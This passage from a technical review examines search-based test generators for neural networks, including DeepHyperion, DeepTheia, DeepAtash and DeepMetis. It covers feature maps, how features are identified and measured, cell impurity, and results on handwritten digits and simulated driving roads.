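The follow-up corrects this second problem. Zohdinasab and colleagues counted every input that DeepJanus and DLFuzz generated along the way, as well as their final results. On digits, the largest lead in filled cells fell from eightfold to threefold. The threefold lead is that of the improved DeepHyperion-CS over DeepJanus, on the map of rotation and discontinuity. DeepHyperion-CS filled almost twice as many cells on that map as the original DeepHyperion, which implies that the original filled a little over one and a half times as many as DeepJanus.

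The recount changed the conclusion more for roads. DeepJanus now had about as many cells with failures as DeepHyperion-CS on two of the three maps, with no significant difference, but it still covered fewer cells overall. DeepJanus had found varied failures on roads, but its archive had discarded most of them.

After the correction, DeepHyperion still has an advantage on digits, and it appears early. In the follow-up, both versions of DeepHyperion overtook the other tools within the first three minutes of the one-hour budget. For roads, the stronger reason to choose DeepHyperion is its map, since DeepJanus does not organise its results by feature.

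### How a cell can reward the wrong digit

Competition within each cell can favour mislabelled inputs, an effect that the counts of failures do not reveal. In the 2021 version, a failing input can always be replaced by one that fails more badly. Suppose a cell holds a 5 that the network narrowly misreads as a 6, with a score of −0.05. A mutant that the network reads as a 6 with more confidence, at −0.60, will replace it. The lowest, and therefore best, possible score is −1, and a mutant reaches it most surely by becoming a proper 6. The network would then be classifying the digit correctly, and the generator's label of 5 would be wrong.

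DeepJanus has less of this problem because its fitness function does not reward worse failures. We therefore cannot assume that the share of its frontier digits that people still recognised would be the same for DeepHyperion.

The features do not prevent a digit's label from changing. On a map of rotation and boldness, closing the six-pixel gap that separates a 5 from a 6 hardly affects rotation and changes boldness by less than the width of one cell in the example above, so the 5 and the 6 may well compete for the same cell. Zohdinasab and colleagues remark that the bold 5s with a closed circle could pass for a 6 or a 9, but they count these digits as failures of the network. The paper relies on the input model for validity and reports no survey or other human check of whether the generated digits were still 5s. Some of the 7,292 failures are likely to be correct classifications, but the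 published figures are not enough to determine how many.

The follow-up made two changes that should help. First, it caps the score at −0.1, so a failing input is no longer replaced by a worse failure. The stated purpose was to keep extreme failures from dominating the search, but the cap also removes the reward for drawing a perfect 6. Second, a mutated digit must stay within a Euclidean distance of 2 from its seed. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, which seems the most likely scale, this allows a change equivalent to four pixels turning from black to white. Closing a six-pixel gap would exceed the limit, but a 5 whose lower curve is only three pixels from closing could still become a 6. None of the follow-up's four research questions concerns validity, so it does not measure how these changes affect the labels.

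For roads, whose labels cause less trouble than those of digits, a feature map can also help with validity. If one axis is the smallest radius, a tester can draw the highway guideline as a line across the map, discount failures on bends tighter than the guideline allows, and investigate the rest. A digit map can't be used this way because none of its axes measures whether a shape is still a 5.

### Illumination search in 2025 and 2026

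*Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2026) presents DeepTheia, the most direct successor to DeepHyperion. DeepTheia keeps the MAP-Elites loop but takes the features from the inner layers of a neural network, so nobody has to define them by hand. This makes it possible to apply the search to photographs from ImageNet. Since photographs have no input model, DeepTheia changes them with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that the team trained further on pictures of the relevant class. The model receives the photograph and a text prompt that names the class, such as "pizza". For digits, DeepTheia still uses the curve model.

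To judge the maps, the paper uses average cell impurity. For each cell this is

1 − (p² + q²)

where p is the share of inputs that fail and q the share that the network handles correctly. A cell where all the inputs fail, or none do, has an impurity of 0. An even split gives 0.5, and nine failures in ten give 0.18. Low impurity means that an input's place on the map predicts fairly well whether it will fail.

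Across ten runs on digits, the useful DeepTheia map with the most filled cells used features from VGG16. It had 346 filled cells and an impurity of 0.052. DeepHyperion-CS filled between 269 and 289 cells with an impurity between 0.031 and 0.083, depending on the features. DeepTheia's automatic features thus separate failures from correct results about as well as DeepHyperion-CS's human-defined ones. Ranking the maps by filled cells alone would have been misleading. The highest number, 357, came from the features of a deliberately poor classifier, which scattered similar digits over many cells and produced a map with an impurity of 0.169.

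Impurity has its own weakness, because a cell with a single input always scores 0. Zohdinasab and colleagues report that about 40% of cells had only one input, whichever network supplied the features.

The results for photographs are more modest. In three-hour runs, DeepTheia filled 146 to 185 cells for pizzas and teddy bears, while the training photographs of the same classes filled 229 to 276. The search was useful because it found failures, with a low impurity of 0.011 to 0.061.

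DeepTheia's human study tested whether images in the same cell look alike. People saw four images from one cell beside four from distant cells and chose the group whose images were more alike. About 78% of the answers picked the group from a single cell, for both digits and photographs, which supports the claim that a cell collects similar images. The study did not test whether a generated 5 is still a 5. The paper assumes that slight changes preserve the label and says that the text prompt guarantees this for photographs, but a prompt can only make the right object more likely.

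A retraining experiment gives some evidence about whether the assumed labels are correct. The team trained the digit classifier further on half of the failing inputs, using those labels, and its accuracy on the other half rose from 0% to over 99%. This could happen even with wrong labels, since both halves would contain the same errors. But accuracy on the original test set stayed at about 99.3%, and accuracy on real 6s would probably have fallen if a large share of the new "5s" had really been ordinary 6s. For photographs, accuracy on unseen failing images reached 63% at best, with large differences between runs, and accuracy on the original images fell from about 79% to 77%. The same drop occurred when the team retrained with plain Stable Diffusion pictures, so the retraining procedure is a more likely cause than wrong labels.

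Feature maps are also used for tasks other than generating tests. The DeepTheia paper lists selecting tests, predicting failures, explaining misbehaviour and assessing whether a set of tests is adequate. To assess adequacy, a tester places tests from different generators on a common map and compares how much of the map each generator covers. The 2021 slides already included this proposal and listed the 2022 competition for road generators as an application.

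*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) applies quality-diversity search to the ground that a robot has to cross. It also cites CaDRE, which uses the same kind of search to generate safety-critical scenarios for autonomous vehicles. The paper warns that these searches often need a lot of computation, because they have to find a good solution for every cell. Newer algorithms such as CMA-ME and CMA-MAE need less because they combine MAP-Elites with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that uses earlier results to choose the directions in which it changes a solution. DeepHyperion and DeepTheia still mutate in random directions. A search that needs fewer attempts would save considerable time on road tests, where each attempt takes minutes.

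## How the features of the map are chosen and measured

DeepHyperion needs the axes of its map and a formula for placing tests on each axis before the search starts. Zohdinasab and colleagues find both in two steps. In open coding, people describe how sample inputs differ. In metric identification, developers write formulas to measure those differences and keep the formulas that agree with people's ratings.

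### Open coding

Open coding comes from qualitative research, where people label material without a fixed list of categories. The assessors see each input with the system's response, such as the predicted digit or the path of the car. They tag the input with a feature name and a value on a rating scale, usually with five levels. For the boldness of a digit, −2 means a very thin stroke and 2 a very thick one. A web application distributes the inputs and lists the existing tags, so an assessor can reuse a name or add a new one.

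The work begins with a pilot in which two people rate each input. The assessors then meet to agree on what each feature means and to settle any ratings that differ by more than one point. They can also add features they overlooked. After that, one rating per input is enough.

Three of the paper's authors assessed the digits. In the pilot, they rated 30 random MNIST images and identified boldness, smoothness (the absence of sharp angles) and discontinuity (how far the stroke breaks into separate pieces) as features. They added rotation at the meeting, then rated another 600 images, 200 each.

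All four authors rated 40 random roads in the pilot and 400 afterwards. The application showed each road from above, with boxes representing the car to show scale. The assessors identified smoothness (how gentle the turns are), complexity (how many turns there are) and orientation (how many compass directions the road covers).

Zohdinasab and colleagues count two ratings as agreeing if they differ by at most one point. This rule is lenient, since two people choosing at random from a five-point scale would agree 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible combinations). The 66% agreement on the smoothness of digits is therefore not far above chance, whereas agreement on boldness and discontinuity reached 100%. Nobody rated rotation during the pilot, so the 100% that Zohdinasab and colleagues list for it in their follow-up means only that everyone at the meeting agreed on the definition.

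### Metric identification

The developers next compute several candidate metrics for the rated inputs and compare them with the ratings, using Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the rating of input i, yᵢ is the value of the metric for that input, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The coefficient r is 1 if the metric rises in a straight line with the ratings, −1 if it falls in a straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Suppose the assessors rate the boldness of three digits as −2, 0 and 2, and the digits have 70, 120 and 110 light pixels. Then r = 80 / √(8 × 1,400), or about 0.76.

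For each feature, Zohdinasab and colleagues choose the metric with the highest correlation, provided the correlation is statistically significant (p below 0.05). The table gives the best metric they found for each feature in 2021.

| Feature | Metric | Agreement in pilot | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit: discontinuity | Sum of the distances between consecutive sections of the digit | 100% | 0.90 |
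| Digit: boldness | Number of pixels brighter than 127 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Digit: rotation | Slope of a straight line fitted to all non-black pixels | Not measured | 0.43 |
| Digit: smoothness | Average angle of the Bézier curves | 66% | 0.05 |
| Road: orientation | Number of 10° sectors, out of 36, that the road's directions cover | 89.5% | 0.66 |
| Road: complexity | Number of changes of direction above 5° | 87.5% | 0.63 |
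| Road: smoothness | Smallest radius of a circle through three consecutive waypoints | 95.8% | 0.58 |

All the correlations except the one for digit smoothness are significant, with p below 0.002. But with 630 rated digits, any correlation above about 0.08 would be significant, so the size of the correlation matters more. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit to the other explains. This share is 81% for discontinuity, 45% for boldness and only 18% for rotation.

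One likely reason for the lower figures is that the assessors rated all ten digits together. The number of light pixels depends on a stroke's length as well as its thickness. A 1 with a stroke 20 pixels long and 4 wide has about 80 light pixels, while an 8 with a stroke 50 pixels long and 2 wide has about 100, so the thin 8 scores as bolder. Similarly, the diagonal stroke in an upright 7 tilts the fitted line. These effects should matter less on a map of only 5s, like those in the experiments. A tester could check this by computing the correlation for 5s alone.

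Zohdinasab and colleagues dropped digit smoothness because people had trouble judging it and no metric matched their ratings. The choice of metric may have contributed to the mismatch. According to the follow-up, the assessors agreed at their meeting that smoothness depends most on whether a digit has sharp angles, but an average can hide a single sharp angle. A digit with one angle of 90° and eleven of 5° has an average of about 12°, the same as a digit with twelve angles of 12°. The metric for road smoothness avoids this problem by using only the sharpest bend. Another difficulty is that the traced outline of a digit has to turn sharply at the end of a stroke, even when the handwriting is smooth.

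### From radius to curvature

In the follow-up, Zohdinasab and colleagues replaced the smallest radius with the maximum curvature, which is 1 divided by that radius. The correlation with the smoothness ratings was about as strong, at −0.60 compared with 0.58 before. It is negative because curvature increases as a road becomes less smooth.

Their reason for the change was the spacing of values along the axis. The smallest radius varies widely among smooth roads, which seldom cause trouble, so these roads take up much of the map. On the 2021 map the values run from 12 to 109, most likely in metres. With 25 cells on the axis, the two metrics divide that range as follows:

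| Smallest radius of the road | Cells on a radius axis | Cells on a curvature axis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 20 metres | 2 | 11 |
| 20 to 60 metres | 10 | 11 |
| 60 to 109 metres | 13 | 3 |

The highway guideline of 14.3 metres falls inside the first cell of the radius axis, which covers 12 to 15.9 metres, so a tester who looks only at the cells can't distinguish roads that break the guideline from those that barely meet it. On the curvature axis, the values that break the guideline span more than four columns.

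### Features of the input and of the behaviour

The features in the table are structural. A program can compute them from the input alone, before running the system under test.

Behavioural features describe what the system does with the input. The assessors saw the system's responses during open coding, but the features they identified were all structural. Zohdinasab and colleagues took two behavioural metrics for the car from an earlier study of driving quality by Jahangirova and colleagues. These are the standard deviation of the steering angle, which the follow-up treats as a measure of passenger comfort, and the car's mean lateral position, which it treats as a measure of safety. Neither paper reports a correlation between these metrics and human ratings.

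The 2021 paper defines lateral position as the mean distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane, so a high value should mean that the car drives near the edge. However, the paper's discussion of the map associates lower values with driving closer to the edge. Anyone who reuses the metric should check whether high or low values indicate driving near the edge.

The standard deviation of the steering angle ignores the order of the readings. Suppose one car steers 10° left for ten seconds and then 10° right for ten seconds, while another switches between the same two angles every second. Both have a standard deviation of 10°, but the first could be driving calmly through an S-bend, and the second would be very uncomfortable to ride in.

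A generator can compute a behavioural feature only after running the system, because the car's steering depends on the images it receives while driving. For roads, this takes a simulation of several minutes before the generator can place the test in a cell. With structural features, it could find the cell first and skip roads that belong in crowded ones. A road's behavioural features can also change when developers retrain the driving network. The road may then move to another cell, which makes the maps before and after retraining harder to compare.

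Behavioural features can still be worth measuring, because they describe conditions that the shape of the road does not determine. If failures cluster where the steering angle varies a lot, developers know to examine how the network steers, even if the roads have little in common.

### What the labelling costs

According to the follow-up, labelling took up to one minute per image. Since two people rated each input in the pilot, the digits needed 2 × 30 + 600 = 660 assessments, or at most 11 person-hours. The roads needed 2 × 40 + 400 = 480 assessments, or at most 8 person-hours. Each digit assessor spent under four hours, and each road assessor at most two.

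These estimates exclude the meetings, the web application and the design of the metrics. Designing metrics is probably the hardest to budget for, since it can fail, as it did for digit smoothness. The assessors were software-testing researchers looking at digits and simple roads, whereas medical images would require specialists, whose time costs more.

Testers with less time could rate fewer inputs. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.67 is about 0.62 to 0.71 with 630 rated images and about 0.55 to 0.77 with 100, which take less than two hours to rate. The wider interval is still narrow enough to distinguish a useful metric from one like the average angle.

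### How a map can mislead

A feature that is not an axis of the map cannot show up as a cause of failure. DeepHyperion's digit maps have no axis for smoothness, although repeated mutations can put visible kinks in a digit's outline. If kinks caused failures, the failures would appear under whatever boldness or rotation the kinked digits had. The assessors had little chance to notice kinks because they rated ordinary MNIST digits, not generated ones. Including some generated failures in the pilot would help assessors notice such features.

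Zohdinasab and colleagues used two features at a time so that people could read the maps, although their algorithm allows more. With 25 cells per axis, a third feature would raise the number of cells from 625 to 15,625, and most would stay empty in a search that can simulate only a few hundred roads.

A weak metric can also mislead a developer about which property of an input is responsible for a failure. Zohdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics might not quantify the features accurately. Digits that look equally tilted to people can fall in different columns along the rotation axis.

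A metric may also depend on how it is implemented. On a bend with a radius of 30 metres, the road changes direction by 3.8° over 2 metres and by 9.5° over 5 metres. With the 5° threshold for a turn, a program that divides the road into 2-metre segments would not count this bend, while one that uses 5-metre segments would. Turn counts are therefore comparable only between roads with the same spacing of points.

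Cell size affects how widespread the failures look, because each cell displays its worst test. Suppose 50 of the 625 cells on a map, or 8%, contain a failure. If a tester merges the cells into 25 larger ones and each happens to include two of the 50, every cell on the new map will show a failure, though the tests are the same. A very fine grid leaves too few tests in each cell to estimate how often the system fails there. The follow-up recommends using more than 25 cells per axis, which its developers found enough to separate failures from correct behaviour. That advice suits digits better than roads, because a search can simulate relatively few roads.

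Some cells are blank because no input can fill them. On a map of number of turns and smallest radius, for example, a road with no turns cannot have a tight bend, provided that the program counts turns reliably. If testers measured coverage as the percentage of filled cells, they would count such combinations as missing tests. Testers can use geometry to rule out some blank cells, and they can show that others are reachable by finding a real input that belongs there.

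### Features from inside a network

Open coding gets harder as inputs become more complex. In her thesis, Zohdinasab writes that human-defined features could not be defined for ImageNet photographs. DeepTheia, which she first described there in 2024, finds an image's place on the map as follows:

1. A network converts the image into a long list of numbers, called a feature vector. This can be the network under test, read just before its final softmax layer, or VGG16, read after its last pooling layer. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, VGG16 gives 25,088 numbers.
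2. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the vector to two numbers. PCA finds the direction in which the vectors of the training images vary most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures most of the remaining variation. The image's position along these two directions gives its coordinates.
3. DeepTheia converts the coordinates into a cell in the same way as DeepHyperion.

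The axes that PCA produces have no names, and they capture variation in general, which may have nothing to do with failures. If photographs of pizza differ mainly in their backgrounds, the first axis may well describe the background.

Zohdinasab compared the automatic features with the expert ones on unaltered MNIST test images, which removes any effect of the search. The images filled 272 cells with VGG16's features, but only 88, 93 and 217 with the three pairs of expert features. The two pairs that include discontinuity filled the fewest cells, probably because most ordinary digits have few gaps and so fall in the same part of that axis. The average impurity was at most 0.008 on all these maps, so hardly any cells mixed failures with correct results. This is weak evidence about the features, however, because a classifier with over 99% accuracy fails too rarely to make many cells impure.

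The features of the deliberately poor classifier gave a much higher impurity on the same images, 0.196 over 278 cells. Zohdinasab concludes that a strong network groups similar behaviour better, but the poor classifier's higher error rate explains at least part of the difference. The poor classifier must have supplied the failures as well as the features, because the good classifier makes too few errors to produce such a high impurity. The good classifier misreads about ten of the roughly 900 test images of a 5, and even if each error made a separate cell as impure as possible, the average impurity would stay below 0.02. The good results with VGG16 are more useful in practice, because developers can use VGG16 before they have a strong network of their own.

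People in DeepTheia's human study could see that images from one cell resembled each other, but they were not asked what the images had in common. A developer who doesn't know what the images share may not know what to fix. Named features don't guarantee a useful explanation either. In another part of the thesis, Zohdinasab compared maps with expert-defined features to LIME and Integrated Gradients, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the network's output. In 28% of cases, the software engineering experts who answered the questionnaires found none of the explanations useful.

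Researchers who use MAP-Elites outside software testing have the same difficulty with predefined features. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) says that relying on such features makes the algorithm less flexible, and cites AURORA, an earlier method that learns the features during the search. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) takes its features from a vision embedding model, a network that represents images as vectors, and keeps all 2,560 dimensions. An ordinary grid is impossible with that many dimensions because the number of cells grows exponentially with them. The algorithm instead fixes the maximum number of cells and moves them as the search reaches new regions. This preserves information that PCA would discard, but it does not give developers a map with two readable axes.

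### Features from language models

A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, could in principle both find and name features. The closest counterpart to open coding is SSD-LLM, a method described in *ConceptScope* (2025). A vision-language model writes captions for a set of images. A language model then picks out the main attributes in the captions, such as backgrounds or actions, refines the list and assigns the attributes to the captions. These steps resemble the tagging, the meeting and the final labelling in open coding. The result is a set of categories, but a map axis needs an order, so a tester would still have to turn a category such as "thick stroke" into a scale.

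Detect, the tool from *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, finds features by changing one number at a time inside a StyleGAN image generator. Its generator for faces has 9,088 of these numbers, called channels. Detect keeps the channels to which the network under test is most sensitive. If changing one of them lowers the network's score for its answer by more than a set amount (40% in one experiment), Detect uses a vision-language model to check whether the change affects the property that the network is supposed to recognise. The model's input is the original image, the changed image and a mask of the difference. For a network that detects glasses, for example, a change to the eyebrows should make no difference. Detect repeats this for several images and takes a majority vote.

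The team checked these judgements against human answers, collecting 1,069 across this task and image relabelling. Judging relevance was harder for the models than relabelling. The team also considers general-purpose models unreliable for medical images and closely related species, where the judgement requires an expert. Detect does not build a feature map, but the channels it finds could serve as axes. The generator can set these channels directly, which is an advantage over DeepHyperion's features, although changing one channel sometimes alters other things in the image.

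Other recent tools use language models at different stages. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses a vision-language model to find groups of misclassified images that have something in common, so it identifies the features after the failures. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) presents STELLAR-D, which uses a language model to write test requests for a conversational system. The tool takes content, style and perturbation features as input, such as the type of venue a user asks for or a misspelling. The search chooses values for these features, and the model then writes a matching request. No metric is needed to place the test on the map, but a tester still has to check that the request has the chosen features.

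It is less clear how well these models would measure the features that matter for digits. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used language models to describe what groups of images had in common, then compared the results with human judgements. The correlation was 0.76 for regularities of meaning, such as the kind of object shown, but only 0.54 for visual regularities, the category that includes boldness and rotation. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) found that CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, had an accuracy of only 14.8% under changes of brightness. A test generator that changes brightness could therefore move an image along an unrelated axis because the model measured it wrongly. That study relied on concepts defined by people and left their automatic discovery to future work.

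Testers can use metric identification to check such features before using them. A tester could have people rate 100 images for a feature that a model proposes, then correlate their ratings with the model's scores. If the correlation is close to the 0.05 found for digit smoothness, the feature should not be an axis, even if its name sounds plausible.

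## How the search can be directed at productive inputs, chosen features or planted faults

An input model determines which inputs a generator can produce, and the tester chooses what to search for among them. DeepJanus and DeepHyperion run different searches on the same models of digits and roads. Three other tools also use the digit model. Like DeepHyperion, DeepHyperion-CS fills a feature map, but it more often selects parents whose offspring have been added to it. DeepAtash targets a single map cell that the tester selects, and DeepMetis searches for inputs that reveal faults planted in copies of the network.

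### Parents with a good record

DeepHyperion picks each parent at random, so a parent whose offspring never earn a place on the map gets as many chances as one whose offspring often do. In DeepHyperion-CS, Zohdinasab and colleagues give every input x on the map a contribution score:

CS(x) = CC(x) / SC(x) if SC(x) is above 0, and 1 otherwise

SC(x) is the number of times the search has selected x as a parent. CC(x) is the number of times an offspring of x was kept because it filled an empty cell or replaced a weaker test. If the search has selected an input ten times and kept four of the offspring, the input's score, CC(x)/SC(x), is 0.4. A new input starts at 1. If its first offspring is discarded and its second is kept, the score drops to 0 and then rises to 0.5.

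DeepHyperion-CS makes half of its selections at random. In the other half, it ranks the inputs by score and mildly favours the higher ranks. Under the standard form of linear ranking, the chosen bias of 1.5 makes the top input three times as likely to become a parent as the bottom one in these ranked selections. Over all selections, the ratio is 5 to 3, so an input that scores 0 can still become a parent.

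The starting value of 1 probably accounts for much of the effect. An offspring that reaches a new cell goes straight to the top of the ranking, so the search tends to continue from the edge of the explored region. The cap on the fitness score also helps, because parents lose rank when their offspring keep landing in cells that already hold a failing test.

DeepHyperion-CS and DeepHyperion share the same code, so comparing them isolates the effect of the selection rule. DeepHyperion-CS found failures in significantly more cells for five of the six pairs of features, all except steering variation and curvature on roads. It filled significantly more cells for four of the six. The largest gain was on the digit map of rotation and discontinuity, where it found failures in over 120 more cells. Much of this gain came from rotation values below −60, on an axis from about −181 to 182, where DeepHyperion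 missed large areas and DeepHyperion-CS found many failures. The two tools' probability maps for discontinuity and boldness look much alike.

Zohdinasab and colleagues also report that DeepHyperion-CS was up to 65% more efficient. They measure efficiency as the area under a curve of the number of cells with failures over time. By this measure, a tool that finds failures in 100 cells within the first minute and then finds no more scores about the same over an hour as one that climbs steadily to 200. The 65% therefore reflects both speed and the final result, and does not mean that the tool needs 65% less time. The figure comes from the map of rotation and discontinuity, where DeepHyperion-CS also had its largest final lead.

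Across both failures and filled cells, DeepHyperion-CS had a significantly larger area in all six comparisons on digits but in only three of six on roads. One likely reason is that a road search can run only a few hundred simulations, too few to build up much of a record for most parents.

### AsFault, and which inputs to count

For roads, Zohdinasab and colleagues added AsFault to the comparison. AsFault generates longer roads than the other tools, so they cut each road into segments and placed the segments on the map separately. One AsFault test could therefore fill several map cells, but it also took longer to simulate. They replaced AsFault's failure criterion with the one the other tools used.

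AsFault found almost no failures in any run. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that it may be better suited to higher speeds and longer roads. This is plausible, since the driving network learned from drives at up to 25 kilometres per hour, and a bend that is hard at high speed can be easy at 25. AsFault was a poor choice for testing this slow car, but the result is little evidence of how it performs in the conditions it was designed for.

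The ranking of the other tools depended partly on which inputs were counted. The black-box analysis counts only the tests that a tool returns, while the white-box analysis counts everything it generated during the run. Both analyses give the same map for DeepHyperion-CS, because a cell stays filled when a better test replaces the old one. They also agree for AsFault, which returns every road it generates. DLFuzz returns all its failures but leaves out the inputs that the network handled correctly, so the white-box analysis raises only DLFuzz's number of filled cells.

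The choice between black-box and white-box analysis matters most for DeepJanus, which matched DeepHyperion-CS on two road maps, but only in the white-box analysis. The two members of a pair usually share a cell, so DeepJanus's final output fills hardly any cells beyond those with failures. The black-box figures suit a tester who reads only each tool's final output, while the white-box figures are a fairer measure of what each search can find.

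Zohdinasab and colleagues also compared the maps with the training data. On the map of roads by steering variation and curvature, DeepHyperion-CS found failures in an average of 12.1 cells that no training road had reached. It found none in cells that training roads had reached without causing failures. A developer will want many more tests from the failing cells that the training data missed, but a search over the whole map produces them slowly.

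### Aiming at one cell

*DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) searches for failing inputs with features that the tester specifies. It is intended for a system that, in use, receives inputs that were rare in its training data, such as a digit classifier trained on few 5s tilted to the left. The developers need more such inputs to test and retrain the network.

The tester specifies a range for each feature, and together the ranges define the target cell. For each feature, DeepAtash takes the amount by which an input falls outside the range, divides it by the width of the range and rounds up. The sum over the features is the input's distance from the target:

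d(x, c) = Σ ⌈gᵢ / sᵢ⌉

where gᵢ is the gap along feature i and sᵢ the width of the target range. Suppose the target is 2 to 6 on the first feature and 6 to 8 on the second, and an input has the values 8 and 3. The gaps are 2 and 3, so the distance is ⌈2/4⌉ + ⌈3/2⌉ = 1 + 2 = 3 cells. The upper end of a range belongs to the next cell, so a value of exactly 6 on the first feature counts as one cell away.

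DeepAtash has two versions of the search. One minimises only an input's distance from the target cell. The other uses NSGA-II, the algorithm behind DeepJanus, to minimise both the distance and the evaluation score while keeping inputs different from those already in the archive. The archive accepts inputs from the target cell and its neighbours until it is full (81 inputs for digits). After that, DeepAtash compares each new input with the archived input furthest from the target and keeps the closer one. It breaks ties by closeness to failure, then by diversity.

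Because of this order, a digit inside the target cell that the network classifies correctly can displace a misclassified digit from a neighbouring cell. When the search ends, DeepAtash removes all correctly handled inputs, so the tester may end up with neither. Because of this filter, an empty result for a cell can mean either that no input can have those features or that the network handles such inputs well. A tester can tell which by checking the archive before the filter runs.

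### Diversity in a latent space

The third objective needs a measure of how different two inputs are. Zohdinasab and colleagues tried pixel distance, which is a poor guide to how different two digits look, and two alternatives. One compares heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced the network's answer. The other passes both images through a variational autoencoder and measures the distance between their latent vectors, which are much shorter than the list of pixels and leave out much irrelevant detail.

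DeepAtash uses the latent space only to compare inputs. It still changes digits by moving control points, so the constraints of the input model apply in every version. On digits, averaged over the targets, NSGA-II with latent distance produced significantly more failing inputs near the target than the other versions did, and its inputs were more varied.

### How much the aim helped

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested DeepAtash on the digit classifier and on a network that judges whether a film review is positive or negative. They had no data from real use, so they chose targets from DeepHyperion's probability maps. The targets were of three kinds:

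- dark cells, where failures are very likely and the Wilson interval supports the estimate,
- grey cells, which contain inputs but have a misbehaviour probability of at most 0.8, and
- white cells, which are empty but lie close to filled ones.

Targeting the grey cells can reveal failures where the network seems reliable, while targeting the white cells tests whether the search can produce missing combinations of features.

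DeepAtash generated up to 29 times as many failing inputs with the requested features as the latest version of DeepHyperion, which Zohdinasab identifies in her thesis as DeepHyperion-CS. Both tools had an hour per run, the same seeds and the same ways of changing an input, so the difference comes from the search.

The size of that difference is partly due to the choice of targets. DeepHyperion had never filled the white cells, and it had produced fewer inputs than average in the dark and grey cells. These targets are realistic, because a tester would use DeepAtash for exactly such cells, but the baseline was bound to do badly on them. The ratio would be smaller for a cell that DeepHyperion fills often.

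### Fewer simulations for roads

Targeting a cell is harder for roads. The search has to try many roads before one falls in the target cell, and nearly all its simulations would run on roads with the wrong features.

Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2024), in *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, solve this with surrogate models, which quickly predict the approximate outcome of a simulation from the shape of the road. Their tool, DeepAtash-LR, uses three such models to predict the car's mean lateral position, the variation of its steering angle and how close it comes to leaving the lane.

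The search runs as follows:

1. For a set share of the time, DeepAtash-LR simulates every road and stores the results.
2. It trains the surrogate models on these results.
3. From then on, it uses predictions to rank new roads and choose parents.
4. If the predictions place a road in the target cell or next to it, DeepAtash-LR simulates that road and uses the real result to decide whether it enters the archive.

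Every archived failure has therefore happened in the simulator. If the model wrongly predicts that a road is near the target, the tool wastes one simulation, but if it wrongly predicts that a road is far away, the tool never simulates that road and may miss a failure without any sign of it. A longer data-collection phase gives better predictions but leaves less time to use them.

On average, DeepAtash-LR generated up to 60 times as many failing roads with the requested features as the baseline. Zohdinasab and colleagues conclude that focused generation is feasible for driving only with a surrogate model. In both papers, they also retrained the systems under test on the generated inputs, which greatly improved performance on the targeted features without significant losses elsewhere. In the 2023 experiments, accuracy on those features rose from 0% to about 99%.

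### Inputs that reveal planted faults

Mutation testing measures how well a test set detects faults. Testers plant a fault in a copy of a program and run the tests on this copy, called a mutant. The test set "kills" the mutant if the results differ from the original program's; otherwise, it has missed the fault.

A network's faults often come from its training, so the tool DeepCrime damages the training process. It can give images the wrong labels, delete part of the training data or choose an unsuitable activation function (the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output). Training is partly random, so even two healthy networks never behave exactly alike. DeepCrime therefore trains 20 healthy and 20 damaged networks, and counts a fault as detected only if the two groups differ in accuracy by a statistically significant and reasonably large amount.

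Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021), in *DeepMetis*, search for inputs that close gaps in a test set. DeepMetis runs each input on several damaged networks and minimises

f₁(x) = eval₁(x) + … + evalₘ(x)

where m is the number of damaged networks. For a digit, eval is the same score as in DeepJanus if the network answers correctly, and −1 if it answers wrongly. Suppose two of five damaged networks misread a digit and the other three score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The total is −2 + 1.1 = −0.9. If a further change makes a third network misread it and the other two score 0.5 and 0.1, the total falls to −3 + 0.6 = −2.4.

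With five damaged networks, the search continues towards digits that most of them misclassify, whereas with only one, the score would stop improving as soon as that network misclassified the digit. Digits that most of the networks misclassify are more likely to expose the planted fault than a quirk of one training run. A second fitness function rewards distance from the inputs in the archive.

DeepMetis adds an input to the archive only if at least one healthy network handles it correctly, and it keeps replacing inputs that all the healthy networks get wrong. The recommended setting uses just one healthy network, which partly guards against inputs whose correct label has changed. If a 5 turns into a proper 6, the healthy network will probably read it as a 6, and DeepMetis will reject it.

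### What DeepMetis added to a weak test set

Riccio and colleagues tested the tool on the digit classifier and on a network that takes a rendered picture of an eye and predicts where the person is looking. The existing test sets were too good for the experiment, detecting 100% of the planted faults for digits and 92.5% for gaze, so the team built weak ones. For digits, they kept only the 4,813 test images that the network classified with full confidence. They chose 12 faults for digits and 10 for gaze that the training data detected but the weak sets did not.

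The table gives the average result for each fault over ten runs. For faults of adjustable severity, detection is the share of the severities revealed by the training data that the test set also reveals. For example, if the training data reveal the fault once 10% of the images are lost, but the test set reveals it only once 25% are lost, the share is 0.74/0.89, or 83%. For other faults, detection is the share of runs in which the enlarged test set revealed the fault.

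| Network and tool | Inputs added | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepMetis | 19 | 2% | 89% |
| Digits, DLFuzz | 91 | 2% | 85% |
| Digits, DeepJanus | 8 | 2% | 61% |
| Gaze, DeepMetis | 517 | 29% | 68% |
| Gaze, DeepJanus | 76 | 29% | 33% |

DeepMetis clearly beat DeepJanus, which had no information about the faults. It was only slightly better than DLFuzz at detecting faults, and the difference was statistically significant for only 2 of the 12. More importantly, DLFuzz needed almost five times as many images, and a person would have to check the label of each one.

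Using five damaged networks instead of one raised detection from 40% to 68% for gaze, but only from 86% to 89% for digits. Using ten or twenty did not improve detection further on average. For one digit fault that Riccio and colleagues timed, a run took 6 minutes with one damaged network, 22 with five and 57 with twenty.

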